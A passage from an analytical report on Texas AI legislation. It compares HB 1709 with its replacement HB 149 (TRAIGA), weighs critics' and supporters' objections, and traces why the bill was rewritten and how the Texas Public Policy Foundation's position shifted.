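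FPF (2025) denied any role in the Texas bill. It said that lawmakers from both parties set the group's agenda, that FPF had served only as a neutral facilitator, and that more than 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector. Members of the group had also said, in IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that one member's model bill did not imply endorsement by the others.

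At least one company, the human resources software firm Workday, endorsed the efforts of the states' working group while facing a lawsuit that alleged discrimination involving one of its hiring tools, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. That does not mean Workday endorsed HB 1709.

### Paperwork, and developers outside Texas

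Ball mainly objected that HB 1709 would make companies liable for discrimination they never intended, and that they would produce endless documents to protect themselves. He compared it with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million and harms above $500 million. The Texas bill had no such thresholds. He added that companies would have to update their documents after each "substantial modification". Leading language models change almost monthly, he wrote, so developers and their customers could expect to be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly."

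HB 1709 required less than Ball believed. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate one that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination", which would exclude many routine updates. It also let one impact assessment cover a set of comparable systems, while Ball thought every use needed its own.

But someone would have had to decide whether each update increased the risk, and a cautious legal department would probably have recorded its reasons every time. The bill encouraged this by presuming that a company had used reasonable care if it met certain duties, most of which involved documents. Ball overstated what HB 1709 required, but he may have been right about how companies would respond.

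He also overstated which developers the bill would apply to. He believed its duties covered any system that "could conceivably be used" as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. As filed, the bill covered systems that were a substantial factor, and it limited a developer's duty of care to "intended and contracted uses". A bank that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for judging loan applications would have taken on the developer's duties itself.

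Ball's objection about open-source AI was stronger. The exemption required developers to try to keep their models out of high-risk uses, and he doubted that anyone who gives a language model away could prevent such uses. He concluded that every provision would probably apply to open-source developers, but the high-risk duties would still have depended on how people used the model. The bans would have applied regardless of use to a developer that didn't qualify for the exemption, unless it was a small business.

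Roberts thought the requirement to keep records of training data would be highly burdensome for models trained on trillions of data points. Meyer noted that this duty appeared to go further than the EU's AI Act, which requires summaries. The Transparency Coalition answered that hospitals, banks and manufacturers have to keep records, and that AI developers already log this information. It also hoped the rule would stop companies from training AI on Texas artists' work without permission. The bill required developers to keep the records but not to publish them or get artists' consent, so it would have helped artists only indirectly.

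Ball called the proposed Artificial Intelligence Council the most powerful AI regulator in America because it could set standards for ethical AI development. The bill's text is less clear about whether the council had that power. It let the council adopt rules "necessary to administer its duties", which were mainly to advise, investigate and train. The council could not impose penalties.

HB 1709 would have reached beyond Texas, since it covered any company above the size limit whose products Texans used. Critics told Meyer that this would amount to regulating developers elsewhere. The Transparency Coalition considered the bill's reach an advantage, because out-of-state rivals would have to follow the same rules as Texas companies.

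TCJL had the opposite worry about HB 149, which applied to out-of-state companies in much the same way as HB 1709. It doubted that Texas courts would have jurisdiction over every out-of-state developer, especially foreign ones that did little business in Texas. Where they didn't, the Texas company that used the software would face the attorney general alone, with little chance of recovering its losses from the developer.

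### The bans and free speech

Roberts thought lawmakers should ban harmful conduct, whatever tools people use for it. He noted that HB 1709 would have stopped a company from running a social scoring system with AI, but not by other means. He was right about the text, and the exemption for small businesses made the bans even more uneven. The exemption covered the whole chapter, so a small company could have built a social scoring system, or an app that makes sexual deepfakes, without violating HB 1709, though the criminal law on such images would still have applied.

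The Transparency Coalition considered the banned uses few and "clearly against the values of Texas". Roberts feared that bans would block valuable uses in areas such as medical diagnosis and cybersecurity, but he did not explain which ban would affect which use. His list also included emotion recognition, which Capriglione had removed.

The Reason Foundation was concerned about biometric security, such as the face scans that banks use to prevent fraud. It believed that companies would need explicit consent for systems that recognize emotions, capture biometric data or sort people by sensitive traits, but HB 1709 had no such rule. The bill banned identifying people with systems developed from both biometric data and images gathered from the internet or other public sources. The ban might have applied to a bank that checked customers' faces against photos they had supplied, but only if its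 software had been developed with such images.

The most serious free-speech objection was to the ban on any AI system "capable of producing" child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Meyer reported warnings that HB 1709 could outlaw general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Ball predicted "mass censorship of generative AI". Matt Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, largely supported the bill but told Meyer this provision raised free-speech concerns.

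The worry is that developers can rarely prove that a model cannot produce a certain image, so to be safe they might block many lawful images too, or keep the product out of Texas. HB 1709 barred interpretations that harmed free speech, but it also required courts to interpret it broadly. Developers would not have known which provision mattered more until a court ruled, and fines for banned uses started at $80,000 per violation.

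### Too broad or too weak

Critics and supporters also disagreed about how many AI systems HB 1709 would have treated as high-risk. The Reason Foundation wrote that the bill could cover any AI tool used in fields such as hiring and lending, even if it had little influence on decisions. That description was close to the October draft's test, but the filed bill treated a tool as high-risk only if it outweighed every other factor in a decision.

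Roberts quoted the new test correctly but called it vague and circular, saying it defined "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" in terms of each other. But the bill defined consequential decisions separately, by their effect on a person's access to things such as housing or credit. The test was vague in another way, since it gave no method for measuring a factor's weight.

Scherer thought the test was too weak. He told Meyer that a company could avoid the law "by simply assigning a human to rubber-stamp algorithmic 'recommendations'", and said this had happened under New York City's law on AI in hiring. The attorney general could have argued that an employee who always followed the software was giving it the most weight. But the attorney general would have needed evidence of how employees made their decisions, and a company that considered its software low-risk would have had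 no impact assessment to hand over.

Consumer advocates wanted a tougher bill in other ways as well. In January 2025 the Consumer Federation of America testified to a multistate group of lawmakers about the Texas bill, a Connecticut bill and a model for other states. It warned against overly broad exemptions and defenses, and called for more money for enforcement and a right for individuals to sue (*CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, 2025). Capriglione had already dropped the October draft's limited right to sue. Scherer rejected Ball's comparison with European law and called HB 1709 much narrower than the EU's AI Act, but still hoped that legislators would close the rubber-stamp loophole before the bill reached the House floor.

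## Why was HB 1709 replaced, and what did TPPF tell lawmakers about the new bill?

HB 1709 never had a committee hearing, so nobody testified for or against it. The House referred it to the Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency on March 14, 2025. *TX HB1709*, a page on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50, lists that referral as the last action before the session ended on June 2 and the bill died. The referral contradicts the Texas Tribune's statement that HB 1709 "never made it to a House committee".

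Capriglione filed HB 149 on the same March day, the deadline for new bills, and the House sent it to the same committee. The shared date was probably a coincidence. The committee's bill list in BillTrack50's *Texas House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee* suggests that the House was referring older bills roughly in numerical order and had just reached the 1700s.

Capriglione chaired that committee. Its minutes for March 26 (Texas House, *The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency*, 2025) show a hearing on HB 149 and do not mention HB 1709. Texas House chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing, so Capriglione apparently chose to let his first bill lapse.

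### What changed between the two bills

The table compares the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* with the new bill, *H.B. No. 149*, as Capriglione filed it, and with the final law.

| | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it, for high-risk systems | Ban on intentional discrimination | Same ban, with exceptions for insurers and banks |
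| Impact assessments and risk policies | Yes | No | No |
| Notice that people are dealing with AI | From companies with high-risk systems | From government agencies | From government agencies and health care providers |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned for government only | Banned for government only |
| Child pornography and unlawful sexual deepfakes | Ban on any system "capable of" producing them | Ban on systems built solely for that | Same, plus sexual chatbots that imitate children |
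| Political viewpoint discrimination | No ban | Banned, including on social media | No ban |
| Consumer appeals | For high-risk systems | For any AI system | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Time to fix violations | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an ordinary uncured violation | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

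Capriglione dropped the category of high-risk systems, and with it nearly every duty that private companies would have had before anything went wrong. He replaced it with an intent standard, under which a company breaks the discrimination rule only if it meant to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. He also dropped the bans on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data and on exploiting people's characteristics to distort their behavior. The ban on identifying people from biometric data or scraped images now covers only government bodies.

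The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, still contains a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. The phrase appears to be left over from HB 1709.

The new bill keeps some of HB 1709's paperwork in another form. If a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can ask the company for a high-level description of the system's purpose, data, outputs and safeguards, and for any known limitations. But someone has to notice a problem first, and a company that never looked for limitations would have none to report.

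HB 149 has no exemption for small businesses, which makes it broader than HB 1709 in one way. Its bans cover even a small company that builds an app solely to make sexual deepfakes.

HB 149 would not require the grocery chain in the earlier example to complete an impact assessment, adopt a risk policy or notify applicants, and the maker of its ranking program would not have to give the chain a report. If the program learned from past hiring records to mark down older applicants, the attorney general could win under HB 149 only by proving that the chain or the maker meant to discriminate. Employment law would still apply.

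Legislators kept changing HB 149 after March. The Insurance Council of Texas, which had unsuccessfully sought an exemption from HB 1709, got one in the House committee's April 2 rewrite. According to the Texas House's *Bill Analysis*, the exemption lifts the discrimination ban for insurers where insurance law already regulates unfair discrimination. The analysis also lists rulemaking power for the Department of Information Resources but none for the new AI council, whose powers had worried critics of HB 1709. In the Texas House's *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025), the Texas e-Health Alliance asked that the rules for health care notices allow for emergencies and for patients' representatives, and the final law allows for both.

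Capriglione later described the law as stricter than its text. He told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. But the law bans intentional discrimination, not mistaken denials, and most insurers are exempt from that ban.

### Why Capriglione changed course

Capriglione gave no public reason when he replaced HB 1709. In February 2025 he was still defending it, telling Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, that "there are valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability". He also said he would keep working with stakeholders. A month later he did not immediately respond when the outlet asked about the new bill.

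In Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, Spencer Ward, executive director of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, called HB 149 "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the previous few months. This is the most direct explanation from anyone close to the drafting, but he doesn't name the stakeholders.

Capriglione's later remarks are more general. In April he told NY1 (2025) that the work had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. After the governor signed the bill, Capriglione told IAPP that he had not wanted it to be "overburdensome" and had been "listening to industry". He also said that Colorado's act regulated high-risk uses, while Texas went after harm from misuse. He did not explain why he had given up Colorado's approach, which he had used until March.

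#### Pressure from critics

Critics of HB 1709 thought Capriglione had listened to them. Czerniawski (2025), a policy analyst at Americans for Prosperity, thanked him in written testimony for removing "onerous and problematic provisions" that "numerous groups, including ours" had flagged. The text of HB 149 supports the claim. Critics had complained most about liability for unintended discrimination, constant paperwork, and a ban that could cover any image generator, and the new bill has none of these. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed the October draft, called the rewrite a "sensible course correction".

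Two changes don't fit this explanation. Free-market critics had complained that the small-business exemption was too narrow, and Capriglione removed it. He also added the ban on political viewpoint discrimination, which they disliked. As filed, the ban would have stopped social media platforms from using AI to remove or demote users for their political speech.

Czerniawski and NetChoice, the technology trade group, both argued that the ban conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court recognized that platforms have editorial discretion over what they publish. Thierer also saw "red flags" in the ban. Capriglione may have had his own reasons for it, since his February defense of HB 1709 mentioned "censorship concerns" as well as algorithmic bias. The ban was still in the House committee's April version but is not in the final law, which instead forbids developing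 or deploying AI systems with the "sole intent" of violating people's constitutional rights.

#### The change in Washington

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, between the filing of the two bills. The Transparency Coalition, which had supported HB 1709, thought this was decisive. It argued in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) that Trump's alliance with large technology companies had made their lobbyists determined to stop any AI rules. It said the effects reached Texas in February, when Capriglione's fellow Republicans "felt the weather change", but the guide does not quote or name any Texas Republican who changed position. Pluribus News wrote only that the criticisms "gained more currency" with the administration's approach to AI.

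The timing gives this explanation some support. Capriglione kept Colorado's basic structure in December and abandoned it in March, though the critics' main arguments had changed little in between. But he had removed several duties from the October draft before Trump took office, so he was already moving in this direction.

Capriglione filed HB 149 before Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to HB 1709 in March and before Congress took up a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, so neither event could have caused the rewrite. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that Texas might have scaled its bill back to persuade Congress not to impose a complete moratorium, but Capriglione told the same reporter that most of the work was finished before the proposal appeared. Brown's theory could still apply to the Senate's amendments in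 late May.

The best-supported explanation for HB 1709's replacement is criticism from business and free-market groups, which is the reason Pluribus News gave in *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, its report on the final vote. The new administration probably made Republican legislators take that criticism more seriously, but this is an inference from dates and political mood. Neither Ward nor Capriglione cited the new administration as a reason.

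### TPPF at the two hearings

The House committee heard HB 149 on March 26. According to the Texas Legislature's witness list, Dunmoyer testified for the bill on TPPF's behalf. One person representing only himself and Tanner Jones of Cicero Action also testified for it. Cicero Action lobbies for the ideas of the Cicero Institute, another Austin think tank. Czerniawski was the only witness against the bill. The Texas Association of Business, the Insurance Council and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified "on" the bill, meaning neither for nor against it.

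The written comments were also mixed. The Insights Association, which represents market research firms, called HB 149 "sensible" and "measured", though it would have preferred a federal law. NetChoice opposed the bill. Besides objecting to the viewpoint ban, it worried that an unclear definition of intent would make developers liable for illegal output that users had prompted. The committee's April version partly addressed the liability concern by protecting a company when someone else uses its system in a banned way. Texas Policy Research, a separate group from TPPF despite the similar name, recommended voting against the bill unless legislators amended it substantially, as it recalled in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*.

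Open opposition had faded by the time the Senate Business and Commerce Committee heard the bill on May 1. The Texas Legislature's list for that day shows Dunmoyer speaking for the bill and nobody against it. Americans for Prosperity, whose main complaint in March had been the viewpoint ban, had moved to neutral. TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) reported that Capriglione had amended the bill on the House floor to add the protection of constitutional rights, which may have helped reduce the opposition.

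TPPF posted a video of Dunmoyer's House testimony, *TPPF’s David Dunmoyer Testifies in support of HB 149*, with a caption that gives his position but not his reasons. His argument to the senators is clearer in a Texas Scorecard report that Dallas Express republished. He testified "in strong support" and presented the bill as the result of years of work. He said businesses were leaving other states that had "moved fast and broke things legislatively".

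The report gives no examples of such departures. If Dunmoyer meant California's vetoed bill and Colorado's act, neither was in force at the time. Companies could have moved in anticipation, but it was too early to know what effect such laws would have.

Dunmoyer also told The Texas Tribune that the bill offered "an environment of compliance rather than punishment" and "protection against a litigious hellscape". Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on real harms but thought enforcement would be weak unless citizens could sue. Dunmoyer pointed to the attorney general's new complaint website and called the attorney general "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". The Tribune put the bill's cost at $25 million, with 12 new positions in the attorney general's office. Whiting and Dunmoyer had already opposed a private right of action in November 2024,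 so TPPF's position on lawsuits, at least, had not changed.

At the Senate hearing, Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a nonprofit that works on economic and social justice, worried that officials might not notice harmful practices in the sandbox until those practices had already hurt people. She suggested letting the new AI council examine the companies taking part. TPPF saw the sandbox as one of the bill's main attractions.

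### How TPPF's position shifted

The House passed HB 149 146 to 3 on April 23. In a statement that day, the Texas Public Policy Foundation said the bill struck a balance between being "pro-innovation and pro-humanity". Dunmoyer called it a "responsible, light touch framework" that gave businesses clear rules. His colleague Greyson Gee said it would protect vulnerable people from "demonstrable harms".

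The Senate approved an amended version 31-0 on May 23, and the House accepted the changes 121-17 a week later, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22. He said in a message from the Office of the Texas Governor that he was signing because it was still unclear whether Congress would stop states from enforcing AI laws.

In May, when HB 149 was close to final passage, the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) argued in *state AI policy preemption* that the proposed federal moratorium would wipe out good state laws along with bad ones. It praised Texas's "outcomes-based" approach, which bans certain harmful uses without imposing "onerous pre-deployment, testing, and licensing requirements". It accused California and Colorado of "burying the industry in red tape" and so helping China. TPPF wanted Congress to narrow the moratorium rather than drop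 it, sparing states whose laws fit the Trump administration's AI policy while still blocking what TPPF called heavy-handed regulation.

Much of HB 149 matches what Whiting and Dunmoyer had recommended in November. The attorney general is the main enforcer, consumers have a place to complain, companies get time to fix violations, and there is a sandbox. The law also includes a version of their idea that following a recognized standard should count in a company's favor. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review is not liable if it substantially complies with a framework such as NIST's.

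But HB 149 has few of the preventive duties they had proposed for private companies. It doesn't require impact assessments, risk programs or audits, and only government agencies and health care providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI. The right to appeal, which they had also recommended, was in the bill as filed but not in the final version. TPPF's press statement and moratorium paper praise the Texas approach but mention none of these gaps.

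TPPF's attitude to industry also seems to have changed. In November, Whiting and Dunmoyer distrusted the technology companies' motives, but by May TPPF was citing companies' input as a reason to trust the Texas bills. Its position on federal action had changed too. In the November paper, TPPF dismissed industry's case for waiting for Congress. In the May paper, it was willing to let Congress block other states' laws as long as Texas kept its own.

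The change was only a partial reversal. The November paper had already called for "light-touch" guardrails and objected to burdensome disclosure before a company released a system. TPPF could also consistently support a yearly impact assessment or audit of software already in use while opposing requirements before release. And by spring HB 149 was the broad AI bill that Texas could pass, so TPPF had good reason to support it even if it would have preferred more. That could explain Dunmoyer's testimony, but the attack on Colorado is harder to explain, because Colorado's act relied on impact assessments and risk management policies, both of which TPPF had recommended to Texas six months earlier.
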